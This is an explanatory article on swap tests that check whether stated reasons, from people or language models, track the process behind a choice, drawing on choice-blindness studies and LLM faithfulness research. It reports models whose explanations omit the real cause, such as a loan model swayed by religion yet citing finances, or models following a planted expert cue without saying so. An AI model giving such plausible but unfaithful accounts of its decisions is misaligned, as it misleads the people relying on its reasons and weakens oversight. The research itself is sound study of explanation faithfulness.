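# Rationale-swap and outcome-swap tests of whether explanations track choices

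## Why a fitting explanation may not be the real reason

Rationale-swap and outcome-swap tests try to determine whether the reason given for a choice came from whatever produced the choice or was put together afterwards to fit it. A person or a language model makes a choice and explains it. The experimenter then replaces the reason, the choice, or some detail of the case, and measures what else changes. Psychologists were asking this question about people by the 1970s. It is now a practical question about large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) because companies use them to screen job applicants, and they can supply a fluent reason for any verdict.

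Suppose an employer gives a model a job description and two CVs and asks for the better candidate. The model picks the first and writes that she has more relevant experience. That may be true, and it may be why the model picked her. But someone who had read both CVs and knew nothing about the decision except its result could have written the same sentence.

Her position in the prompt could have decided the choice instead. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs from the same profession, across 70 occupations, and asked each model which candidate was better qualified. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one of the 22 favoured the first candidate to a statistically significant degree, and the other favoured the second. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure may not hold for current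 ones. They also wrote long answers about the candidates' qualifications, but Rozado used those to extract the chosen name and did not analyse the reasons. The study therefore shows that position influenced the choices, but not how often the answers mentioned it.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) point out in *Fragile Preferences* that a model with no preference between two candidates may choose by position, as a student might always guess C on a multiple-choice test. Position may also overturn a preference that the model otherwise shows. The researchers found such cases when they repeated the comparisons with more random sampling on three small, now old models. In one case, a résumé was 1.5 times more likely to win than a rival, yet the rival could still beat it when placed in the right position. When position only breaks a tie, an explanation such as "more relevant experience" may be true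 of the résumé without being the reason the model chose it.

The *choice* (or outcome, or answer) is the option selected. The *rationale* is the reason stated for it, whether before or after the choice. The *process* is whatever actually produced the choice, such as weights on attributes, a rule, a cue like position in a list, or a computation inside the model. *Surface pairing* is the fit between a rationale and the answer it accompanies. A *rationalizer* is a person or system that produces this fit using only the case and the answer, not the process. Since a rationalizer can produce a good fit, a good fit is no evidence that the explainer isn't a rationalizer.

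### Convincing and faithful

Researchers on interpretability, the study of how to explain what models do, distinguish between an explanation's *plausibility* and its *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a separate text generator, trained on written explanations and attached to a model to explain its decisions. Its output may be very convincing, but nothing guarantees that it has anything to do with how the model decided.

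Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights never reflect what the model relied on.

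*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model gave plausible explanations for opposite decisions. Claude Sonnet 4, in the role of a loan officer, received two versions of an application that differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one version, calling the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer gave religion as a reason, and someone who read only one of them would have had no grounds to object. A single flipped pair could be chance, but over 2,500 applications, signalling a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The effect is small, and for most applicants the finances may have been the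 real reason.

This is partly why Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning process and loses information, so the two will diverge on some inputs. If faithfulness were all-or-nothing, a single such counterexample would always "refute" a method. They would rather know how faithful explanations are for a given model, task or kind of input.

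Many existing tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is false for a single pair of CVs, since a model that weighs experience and a model that takes the first name in the list can choose the same candidate. Over many pairs, with the order reversed in half of them, their choices would differ in some cases. Swapping or changing details is a way to create such cases.

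### Stockings and a job applicant

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position unprompted, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge what would be a plausible cause instead of remembering how they decided. Knit, sheerness and weave seem more plausible than position as reasons for liking stockings.

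The study proves somewhat less than people tend to think, as Nisbett and Wilson partly concede. Shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been a necessary but not sufficient cause, so a shopper who named something else could have been right about the more important factor. And because the effect was measured across the group, nobody can tell which of the 52 shoppers would have taken the right-most pair anyway.

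*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also raises a philosophical objection. It argues that sceptics have tested the wrong thing, because introspection is about the process of deciding and they have asked people about the psychological causes of that process. This may well be a sound defence of introspection, but the shoppers' answers were still wrong about what influenced their choices, and swap tests are concerned with that narrower failure.

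Another experiment in the same article, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to the hiring case. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then reported how each factor had influenced each judgment. Because the factors varied between readers, the experimenters could compare these reports with the actual effects. They also asked observers, who never saw a file, how such factors would influence their own judgments.

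For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated .94 with the actual effects, and the observers' correlated .98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −.31, .14 and .11, and the observers did about as badly. Readers and observers agreed with each other on all four judgments, with correlations from .77 to .99. Each correlation seems to rest on only five averages, one per factor, so the exact values deserve little weight.

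Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation. By this standard, even the excellent reports about intelligence are not evidence of awareness, because the observers could match them. This seems right as a rule of evidence, but a reader who did know her reasons would fail the test whenever those reasons were easy to guess.

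### Prediction, narration and explanation

Wang's position paper *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (May 2026) applies similar reasoning to models that give accounts of human decisions. It separates three claims that researchers tend to treat as one.

*Decision prediction* is the claim that a model captures patterns in what people choose. Accuracy on unseen choices and good calibration support it. *Rationale generation* is the claim that a model produces coherent and psychologically literate accounts of choices. Ratings by readers or experts are the right evidence for it. *Decision explanation* is the claim that the account tracks the structure that generated or shaped the decision. Wang asks for evidence that ties the account to a stated target and separates it from weaker systems that could produce the same results. Success at both prediction and rationale generation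 is not enough to show this, because a good predictor followed by a persuasive narrator would succeed at both even if the narrator's account did not track that structure.

If a recruiter says they chose a candidate "for her experience", this could mean that they gave heavy weight to years worked, rejected everyone below some minimum, or read only that part of the CV. These processes predict different choices in other cases. An explanation vague enough to cover all of them cannot be wrong, so a test cannot support it either.

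Wang then lists the weaker rivals. In the recruiter's case they would look like this:

- A predictor only, which guesses whom the recruiter will pick and has no account of why.
- A predictor plus narrator, which makes the guess and then puts it into words.
- An outcome-conditioned writer, which receives the decision first and composes reasons for it.
- A theory-retrieval narrator, which reproduces familiar psychological vocabulary, textbook explanations or published experimental protocols.
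- A judge-optimized writer, the product of selecting for whatever raters find most plausible.

A study needs to rule out only those of these alternatives that its design allows, but it must state which they are and show how the evidence excludes them. For example, if the model saw the recruiter's decision beforehand and raters score its explanations, it could get full marks just by writing explanations that fit the decision.

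Wang mentions swap tests only briefly, listing "rationale- or outcome-swap stress tests" as possible diagnostics along with counterfactual consistency tests and trials on synthetic agents with known mechanisms. Wang also suggests checking whether explanations stay aligned "when outcomes are withheld, swapped, or counterfactually changed". Wang gives no protocol or data, so anyone who wants to run such a test has to draw the design from other work, including research on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make.

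A study that calls explanations "aligned" should also say what they are aligned with. If an explainer that rationalizes is shown the wrong candidate as the winner, it will write a reason that fits that candidate well but doesn't fit the original choice or the process behind it. Without a named target, high alignment could mean either that the explainer tracks the original choice or that it rationalizes whatever answer it is shown.

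### Whose choice, and which swap

The same tests can examine whether a model's explanation tracks the model's own choice or whether it tracks a human's choice, which is Wang's subject. Success with the model's own choice does not establish success with the human's. A model might give a completely faithful report of how it guessed that a recruiter valued experience, when the recruiter had in fact picked the first CV in the pile. Wang therefore holds that faithfulness to the model's own computation can rule out empty narration but cannot show that the account matches the human source. Humans are also harder to test. An experimenter can give a model the same two CVs a hundred times, in either order, with its memory cleared. A recruiter would remember the CVs, so evidence about the recruiter's process has to come from sources such as further choices, response times and eye movements.

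In both inquiries, a swap is informative only if the experimenter knows what stayed the same. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a standard test that replaces a piece of evidence with evidence from another example and checks whether the system's judgment follows. But the test can also replace the accompanying claim, so the system may be following the claim and ignoring the evidence. A matched version keeps the claim the same, so any shift in judgment must come from the evidence.

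Withholding a rationale is simple when the answer already exists. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a judge model sees a question and another model's answer, and predicts that model's answer to a follow-up question. The judge then repeats the task with the explanation added and everything else unchanged. Withholding is harder when the rationale comes before the answer, because asking for the rationale can change the choice that the comparison should hold fixed. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the main choices, depending on the model.

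| Operation | What the experimenter does | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the outcome | Shows the explainer a choice other than the one it made and asks for the reason | The case and the wording of the request |
| Withhold the outcome | Asks for the reasons that bear on the case without showing which option won | The case and, as far as possible, the request |
| Swap the rationale | Puts in a rationale from another case or explainer, or an altered text | The case and, for a finished explanation, the answer |
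| Withhold the rationale | Removes the rationale, or does not ask for one | The case and the question; the answer too, if it already exists |
| Change the case | Alters one or more features and asks for a new choice | The other features, the explainer and the original rationale, whose implications are under test |

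## What each swap predicts for a true explanation and for a rationalization

X is the case, Z the process, Y the choice and E the explanation. An explainer that tracks the process and one that rationalizes can produce the same E from different inputs. Each swap changes one input, so the two explainers should respond differently.

Suppose shoppers choose between two pairs of headphones. Pair A is cheaper and lighter and has better reviews, while pair B has a longer battery life. Some shoppers go only by price and others only by reviews, so both groups buy A. A third group goes only by battery life and buys B. Here X is the two product pages, Z is the attribute the shopper went by, Y is the pair she bought, and E is the reason she gives.

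### Two causal structures

In the tracking structure, Z causes both the choice Y and the explanation E, so the two agree. For example, a price-driven shopper buys A because it is cheaper, and she says "it was cheaper" for the same reason.

In the rationalizing structure, Z still causes Y, but E comes from X and Y alone. The shopper looks at the product pages, sees that she bought A, and comes up with a reason that fits. Z can influence E only through Y, so among people who bought A, the reasons they give are unrelated to whether they chose by price or by reviews.

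Researchers have deliberately built rationalizers. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) compares a "joint" model, which produces a label and an explanation together, with a "rationalizer" model, which is given the label and explains it. The rationalizer generally wrote better explanations, while the joint model often wrote repetitive nonsense. A current model is unlikely to have that problem, but the comparison shows that working from the case and the answer doesn't make a model worse at writing explanations.

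A causal link from Z to E does not guarantee a true explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes hidden factors, such as model tendencies and biases in the data, that can affect both a decision and its explanation. A bias could cause the choice and also lead the model to give a plausible justification that omits the bias. Below, a *tracker* is an explainer whose reasons depend on the process and usually name it correctly.

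Both structures also assume that E has no effect on Y. This holds for a reason given after the answer, but a model that writes a chain of thought first may use it to reach the answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) treats a chain from instruction to reasoning to answer as the ideal, and contrasts it with a common-cause structure, in which the instruction produces the reasoning and the answer separately. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) extends the analysis to reasoning models by adding a variable for the long "thinking" text that precedes the visible chain of thought. A common cause is a defect in this setting because the reasoning was supposed to produce the answer, but it is the best possible structure for a reason given afterwards. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates "explanatory" faithfulness, which is faithfulness in the ordinary sense, from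 "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the reasoning. An explanation given after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness.

### Changing or hiding the answer

Suppose a shopper chose A because it was cheaper, and an experimenter then tells her she chose B. If she rationalizes, she will cite a reason that favors B, such as battery life. If her explanation tracks her original choice, she will still say "it was cheaper", even though B costs more.

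The clash appears only if a reason for one option is not also a reason for the other. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether a statement follows from a text or an image, gives an example where it would not appear. An annotator's label changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", but both of her explanations depended on whether one could establish that the scene was in Colorado. If an experimenter had swapped those labels, she could have repeated her true reason without visible conflict.

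The outcome swap is more conclusive when the shopper keeps her reason than when she changes it. If she sticks to "it was cheaper", her reason can't have come from the shown answer. If she praises B's battery, she has shown that she can rationalize, but perhaps only when someone misinforms her about her purchase, so her explanation of the real purchase could still have been true.

*Few Shot Rationale Generation* treats sensitivity to the shown answer as desirable in a system meant to explain why a prediction was made. Without an extra training constraint, the paper's system sometimes wrote the same explanation for two different labels. With the constraint, the explanation followed whatever label the researchers assigned, even a wrong one. This sensitivity suits a test of whether explanations track the shown label, but a rationalizer would also follow a wrong label.

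Withholding the outcome leaves a rationalizer with only the case, so it must write something noncommittal or guess the answer. A tracker doesn't have to do either, provided that the process behind the choice has already run and the tracker can still draw on it.

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares rationales that the same models wrote with and without the correct label, on a task about how persuasive an image is. The researchers kept only cases where the model got the label right unaided. Average similarity was 91.6% on one measure of meaning and 91.8% on another, and they conclude that seeing the label may have had limited influence on content. But we would expect this result whether the rationales were true explanations or rationalizations. In these cases the model could work out the label itself, so it could rationalize from that label without being given it.

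### Hiding the reason or changing the case

If the experimenter withholds a finished rationale, a reader has to use the case and the answer to guess how the choice was made. A reader who knows only that a shopper bought A can't tell whether she chose it for its price or its reviews. Her stated reason would help a great deal if it tracks how she chose, but should not help at all if it is a rationalization.

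*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proves a version of this for an ideal reader. If an explanation is a function of the case's features and the model's prediction, an ideal reader who already has both cannot make better decisions by also seeing the explanation. The proof covers explanations without randomness, but a rationalizer that picks at random between two fitting reasons also adds no information about the process. Real readers may have missed that A was cheaper, and a rationalizer could improve their predictions by pointing it out.

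Changing the case lets an experimenter test whether a stated reason predicts the new choice. If A's price rises above B's, price-driven shoppers will switch and review-driven shoppers will not. The experimenter can use a tracker's reasons to predict who will switch, but a rationalizer's reasons add nothing to a prediction based on the case and the original answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* turns this into a working definition, calling an explanation faithful if it mentions the change when the change altered the decision and omits it otherwise. The experimenter doesn't have to identify the hidden factors, because the change is the only controlled difference between the two prompts. A flip in a single pair could still be due to chance.

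### Swapping reasons across answers and within one answer

In a cross-answer swap, the experimenter attaches a B-buyer's reason to a purchase of A. "It has the longer battery life" is not true of A, so the reason no longer fits. This happens whether her reason was a true explanation or a rationalization, because either way it suited B. The swap can identify empty reasons like "it suited me best", which would fit any purchase. Otherwise it shows only that people, including rationalizers, give different reasons for different answers.

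A same-answer swap exchanges reasons between a price-driven and a review-driven shopper who both bought A. "It was cheaper" and "it had better reviews" are both true of A, so each reason still fits the purchase after the swap, whether the original explanations were true or rationalized. If they were true, each shopper now has a reason that did not drive her choice. If they were rationalizations, the swapped reasons are as likely to be right as the originals, because the originals did not depend on what drove each shopper's choice.

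A rationale swap only works if the reasons differ in substance. Exchanging "it was cheaper" for "the price was lower" tests nothing, because both reasons are about price. *In the Eye of the Beholder* counts two rationales as the same when they rest on the same consideration, whatever the wording, which is a sensible rule here.

Swapping reasons between different cases can also create a mismatch that is not evidence of how the choices were made. If a hiring model justifies choosing a nurse by citing ten years in paediatrics, that reason will look absurd next to an accountant's CV, even if both decisions were based on experience. The experimenter can avoid this by swapping reasons between explainers that saw the same case, such as two different models, or by scoring only the attribute that the reason names.

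### The chain rule

Information theory can be used to state compactly why the same-answer swap is more useful. The *mutual information* I(A; B) is the average amount by which learning B reduces uncertainty about A. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity for someone who already knows C. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* states that this quantity is never negative and is zero exactly when A and B are independent once C is known.

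The chain rule for mutual information then says:

I(E; Y,Z | X) = I(E; Y | X) + I(E; Z | X,Y)

The left side is the total information the explanation gives about the choice and the process to someone who knows the case. The term I(E; Y | X) is the information it gives about the choice. This is surface pairing, and a rationalizer can have as much of it as a tracker. The term I(E; Z | X,Y), which the tests are meant to detect, is the information the explanation gives about the process to someone who already knows the case and the choice. It is zero for a rationalizer, because E came from X and Y alone. A cross-answer swap disturbs both quantities, while a same-answer swap on a single case leaves the surface pairing unchanged.

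Some measures of explanation quality mostly capture whether the explanation superficially matches the decision. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) defines "decision fidelity" as how well one can recover the decision from the case and the explanation. The paper notes that an explanation can score highly without containing all the features the decision relied on, so it adds a separate measure for the explanation itself. *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad rationale can score very highly on information about the label just by restating it.

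*REV* (2022) tries to close this loophole by comparing a rationale with a "vacuous" one, which merely combines the input and the label in a sentence, and counting only the new information that supports the label. This is a better way to judge whether a rationale is informative. But a rationalizer can also add new information, such as the fact that A's reviewers praised its sound. That would justify buying A without revealing whether the shopper had read any reviews, so the measure is still about Y rather than Z.

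### The shoppers in numbers

The constructed example has 100 shoppers who buy A for its price, 100 who buy A for its reviews, and 200 who buy B for its battery life. For a purchase of A, the tracker cites the true attribute 90% of the time, the other A-buying group's attribute 5% of the time, and A's lower weight 5% of the time. The rationalizer cites price half the time and reviews the other half. For a purchase of B, both explainers cite battery life.

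| Reasons attached to purchases of A | Tracker | Rationalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the process, original reasons | 90% | 50% |
| Match with the process, after price-driven and review-driven shoppers exchange reasons | 5% | 50% |
| Fit with choice A, before and after that exchange | 100% | 100% |
| Fit with choice A, using reasons from B-buyers | 0% | 0% |

Half the shoppers bought each pair, so the choice has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing either explainer's reason removes all of it, so I(E; Y | X) is 1 bit for both.

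Knowing that someone bought A leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether they went by price or by reviews. The tracker's reasons reduce this to about 0.33 bits, a gain of 0.67. The B-buyers all went by battery life, so there is nothing more to learn about them. Averaged over everyone, I(E; Z | X,Y) is about 0.33 bits for the tracker and 0 for the rationalizer. The totals are 1.33 bits and 1 bit, respectively. If a study measured only the total, the rationalizer could score three-quarters as high as the tracker through surface pairing alone.

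Mutual information measures the dependence between an explanation and the process behind the choice, not whether the explanation is true. A shopper who always named the *other* group's attribute would be wrong every time, but anyone who knew her habit could infer her process perfectly. Swapping reasons between the groups would raise her match from 0% to 100%. The match and the direction it moves are therefore worth reporting alongside any estimate of mutual information.

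### Shuffling many reasons at once

With many shoppers, the experimenter can shuffle all the reasons within a group instead of swapping them in pairs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general procedure as a *local permutation test*. It checks whether two variables are independent once a third, the confounder, is known. The analyst groups the data by the confounder's value and shuffles one variable within each group.

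The case and the answer together can confound a test of explanations, so the experimenter shuffles the reasons only among people who faced the same case and chose the same option. The experimenter then measures how well the shuffled reasons match the process behind each person's choice, and repeats this many times. If the explainers were rationalizing, the original pairing should match about as well as a typical shuffle, so if almost no shuffle matches as well as the original, that is evidence that the reasons carried information about the process.

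This requires several explanations for each combination of case and answer, which is a problem if every CV is different. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, offer a method for confounders with many dimensions. It makes some shuffles more likely than others so that the shuffled variable keeps its relationship to the confounder. The analyst needs a good estimate of that relationship, which here means estimating how likely each reason is given only the case and the answer. A language model that sees nothing else might supply the estimate, since a rationalizer produces its reasons from the same information. Errors in the estimate can produce false positives, so the test could find tracking where there is none.

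### Partial tracking

Real explainers may track their choices some of the time. Suppose 40% of a shopper's reasons come from the tracker and 60% from the rationalizer. Her reasons match the process 66% of the time before the swap and 32% after it. This 34-point drop is 40% of the pure tracker's 85-point drop.

The exchange gives an average for the group, so it cannot show which individual reasons to believe. The percentages could arise if 40% of her explanations were real, but they could also come from an explainer who faintly remembered every decision and always leaned slightly towards the true attribute.

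### Several causes at once

A shopper may care about both price and reviews. If she mentions only price, her reason is true but incomplete, and the experimenter must decide beforehand whether this counts as a match. Wang allows an explanation to have several targets but wants the claim to specify how they are related, such as whether they are rival accounts or joint contributors.

Comparing people who made the same choice can also create a misleading link between causes. Suppose instead that price matters to half the shoppers, reviews independently matter to half, and a shopper buys A if either matters to her. Whether price matters is unrelated to whether reviews do among all shoppers, but the two are related among those who bought A, because if price didn't matter to one of them, reviews must have. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, works through a pair of variables with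 the same probabilities as among A's buyers, and their mutual information is about 0.25 bits.

An explainer who reported only whether price mattered could therefore seem to track reviews too in a same-answer swap between shoppers who did and didn't care about reviews. To prevent this, the experimenter should also hold the other cause fixed by swapping reasons only among A-buyers to whom price mattered equally.

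### A rationalizer that guesses correctly

Sometimes the case and the answer are enough to reveal the process. If A's only advantage were its price, the tracker and any sensible rationalizer would both correctly say that an A-buyer chose it for the price. I(E; Z | X,Y) is then zero for both, because the case and the answer already determine the process. No same-answer swap can separate them, since everyone who bought A did so for the same reason. Nisbett and Wilson's readers were in much the same position when they correctly reported what had shaped their judgments of the applicant's intelligence.

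A less extreme version is probably more common. Suppose 90% of A-buyers go by price and 10% by reviews. A rationalizer that always gives price as the reason will be right 90% of the time, as often as the tracker. Exchanging reasons between the two groups distinguishes the two explainers, because the rationalizer's match stays the same while the tracker's falls to 5%. Shuffling reasons at random would be much less sensitive. Most price-driven shoppers would receive a reason from another price-driven shopper, so the tracker's match would fall only to about 75%. It is better to deliberately include enough shoppers who use the rarer process.

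Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also covers, sets a minimum error rate for guessing a hidden variable, based on the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. Experimenters therefore have reason to choose cases where the answer reveals as little as possible about the process that produced it. If two processes are equally likely given the answer, no rationalizer can be right more than half the time.

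This limit applies only if X includes everything the rationalizer can see. If a shopper's account page says she is on a tight budget, a rationalizer who reads it can guess "price" without any access to her decision. For a language model, everything in the prompt is part of the case. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded a particular wrong option was correct. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of items for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth. Even if the models had mentioned the expert more often, that would not have shown that they were tracking the process, because a rationalizer could have read the same sentence and guessed that it mattered.

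An explanation that doesn't mention the cue is ambiguous as well. Eftekharizadeh notes that the computation behind the explanation may never have used the cue, or may have used it without naming it. Distinguishing these cases requires interventions inside the model, not just more explanations, with controls that match the cue as closely as possible in everything except its identity.

When a model runs without random sampling, the full prompt determines its process, so repeated runs never produce the same answer for different reasons. To get a pair worth swapping, the experimenter has to use different models or train copies of one model to weigh the attributes differently.

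## Swapping the outcome shown to a person

In experiments on logic problems, photographs, moral opinions and AI-written text, psychologists have swapped people's answers for different ones and asked them to explain the replacements. In each experiment, many people justified an answer that wasn't theirs. Fewer of these experiments checked whether the content of a justification came from the answer shown or from the person's actual choice.

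### From alleged solutions to a card trick

In the earliest version, *Rationalization in a reasoning task* (1976), Evans and Wason gave separate groups of people different solutions to the same logic problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to justify whichever solution they had received, and were generally confident in their reasons. This shows that people can justify an answer using only the problem and the answer. Because nobody had made an earlier choice for the reasons to track, the study doesn't show what people do after solving a problem themselves.

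Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed at one, the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For six of the pairs, the participant picked up the photograph and explained the choice. In three of those six, the experimenter had used a card trick to hand over the other face instead.

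The researchers excluded two people who noticed the trick because the experimenter had performed it badly. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total and noticed 46 of them (13%) at once. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or unlimited time to look at each pair. Even people with unlimited time and a less similar set of faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at once.

"At once" here means that the participant gave any sign of noticing during the trial, such as remarking that something had gone wrong with the choice. In an interview afterwards, the researchers asked increasingly specific questions about whether anything had seemed odd, then described the trick, and finally asked anyone who claimed to have noticed it to pick out the swapped photographs. They counted correct picks as detections, or as possible detections if the person also picked unswapped photographs. By the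 most generous count, people detected 26% of the swaps.

The detection rate depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. If the interview had stopped after its opening question, it would have added only one detection. A person who catches one swap will also watch for the next, so the researchers recalculated the rate without any trials that followed a first detection, and it was lower. They were sure that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if the task had been to look for them. Among participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed such a swap.

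Johansson and colleagues knew which face each person chose on each trial and which face that person then explained, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could measure only a group effect. They could therefore trace some of the reasons to one of the two photographs. If someone chose a blonde woman and then claims to have chosen her for her dark hair, the reason must come from the photograph in their hand. If they say "because she smiled" about a solemn face, it must come from the photograph they originally picked. The researchers found reasons of both kinds, along with many, such as praise for a nice face, that could have applied to either photograph.

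They call reasons like the dark hair confabulation and reasons like the smile truthful report. "Truthful" seems too strong, because the smile belonged to the face the person chose but may not be why they chose it. The person could have picked the face on the left out of habit, remembered that it was smiling, and offered that as the reason. An outcome swap can show whether a reason goes with the shown answer or the original choice, but not whether it matches the process that produced the choice.

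### Comparing the explanations

If people make up reasons for swapped choices and report real ones for their own choices, the two sets of explanations might sound different. Raters in the 2005 experiment, who didn't know which were which, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) compared the two kinds of explanation more thoroughly in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, using new recordings of 80 people, who had four seconds to consider each pair. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. Some explanations were short, averaging 20 words. For others, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep the person talking for up to a minute.

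The researchers had originally predicted huge differences. They thought people explaining a choice they never made might hesitate more, hedge more, give fewer details or show less warmth towards the face. So they counted pauses, laughter, phrases such as "I suppose", nouns, adjectives and pronouns, among other things. Only two differences reached statistical significance, both in the longer explanations. When people explained real choices, nouns made up 8.9% of their words, against 7.8% for swapped choices, and positive adjectives made up 4.7%, against 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 recordings, and neither survives a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The word counts were sensitive enough to reveal more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations.

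Of the early results, this one bears most directly on whether ordinary reasons track choices. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had already suggested, in what they called a radical reading, that confabulation may be the norm and truthful reporting may be what has to be argued for. If explanations of real and swapped choices are nearly indistinguishable, perhaps people produce both in the same way.

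As the researchers acknowledge, failing to find differences between the explanations doesn't show that there are none. They also mostly measured how the explanations sounded, and someone who praises the eyes of the wrong face will sound much like someone who praises the eyes of the right one. True and false accounts are often hard to tell apart by their wording. The 2006 article cites research in which untrained people distinguished lies from truths at about chance level, and specialised software was right only 60–65% of the time. The similarity between the explanations therefore doesn't show that people were wrong about why they made their real choices.

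Removing the swaps that people noticed was probably necessary, because someone who objects to the photograph isn't explaining it. But it also removes the trials on which people showed most clearly that they remembered their choice, so the remaining explanations may overstate how readily people rationalize.

### Moral opinions and borrowed arguments

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions, which people ought to know better than a stranger's photograph they saw for a few seconds. Its paper survey covered general moral principles and current controversies, and used a magic trick to reverse some of the opinions people had just given. Scientific American reported that participants read three statements aloud and discussed their responses, and that two of the three statements had changed. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one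 altered statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one.

Those are percentages of people, each of whom had two chances to miss a change, so they can't be compared directly with the 13% of individual swaps that people noticed with faces. They do make it hard to explain the effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, entirely by the choices being trivial. But a person who can argue for the other side of a moral question may still have had a real reason for the side they first took.

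In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier changed who seemed to have written an argument. People solved reasoning problems and wrote arguments for their answers. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems that they thought other people had written, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if the answer it supported was invalid.

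This suggests that people judge their own reasons less strictly than other people's, so someone's satisfaction with their own reason is weak evidence that it is good. The result is not evidence that the argument played no part in the original answer, because a bad argument may have led someone to a wrong answer even if they can see the flaw when a stranger seems to have written it.

### Tracing reasons to a text

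Text makes it easier to trace where a reason came from, because a justification can mention a detail that appears in only one of two passages. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a swap test with text on people who compared two responses and selected the better one, a task AI developers use to train chatbots. (Wu also tested language models.) The 50 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs. On ten trials, they had to justify their choice with only one response on the screen. On four of those ten, the page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected as better.

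Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. By comparison, Wu puts immediate detection in the moral survey at 33–50% of reversals. Wu counted a justification as a detection only if it stated that the displayed response was not the one the participant had selected. If a participant criticised the response and was puzzled that it was worse than they remembered, the swap would still count as undetected.

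Language models then sorted all 200 justifications by the source of their content, and Wu reports that all the classifications were checked manually.

| What the justification contained | Justifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Content from the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content from the response shown after the swap | 42 | 21% |
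| General praise or comment that could fit either response | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The justification page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and sun. The participant clearly rationalized the shown answer, praising it as "specific and accurate" and repeating the line about brightness. Another participant praised a response for its details about what Columbus wanted to do, although those details appeared only in the response no longer on the screen.

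The 91% therefore measures how often participants did not object, not how often they rationalized. Clear rationalizations of the shown response make up 21%. Among the 111 undetected swaps where the justification had a traceable source, 62% of the justifications drew on the original choice. The participants reported nothing unusual, but someone rationalizing the displayed answer could not have produced these reasons. An experiment that records only objections measures whether people notice a swap, but not whether their reasons are based on the shown response.

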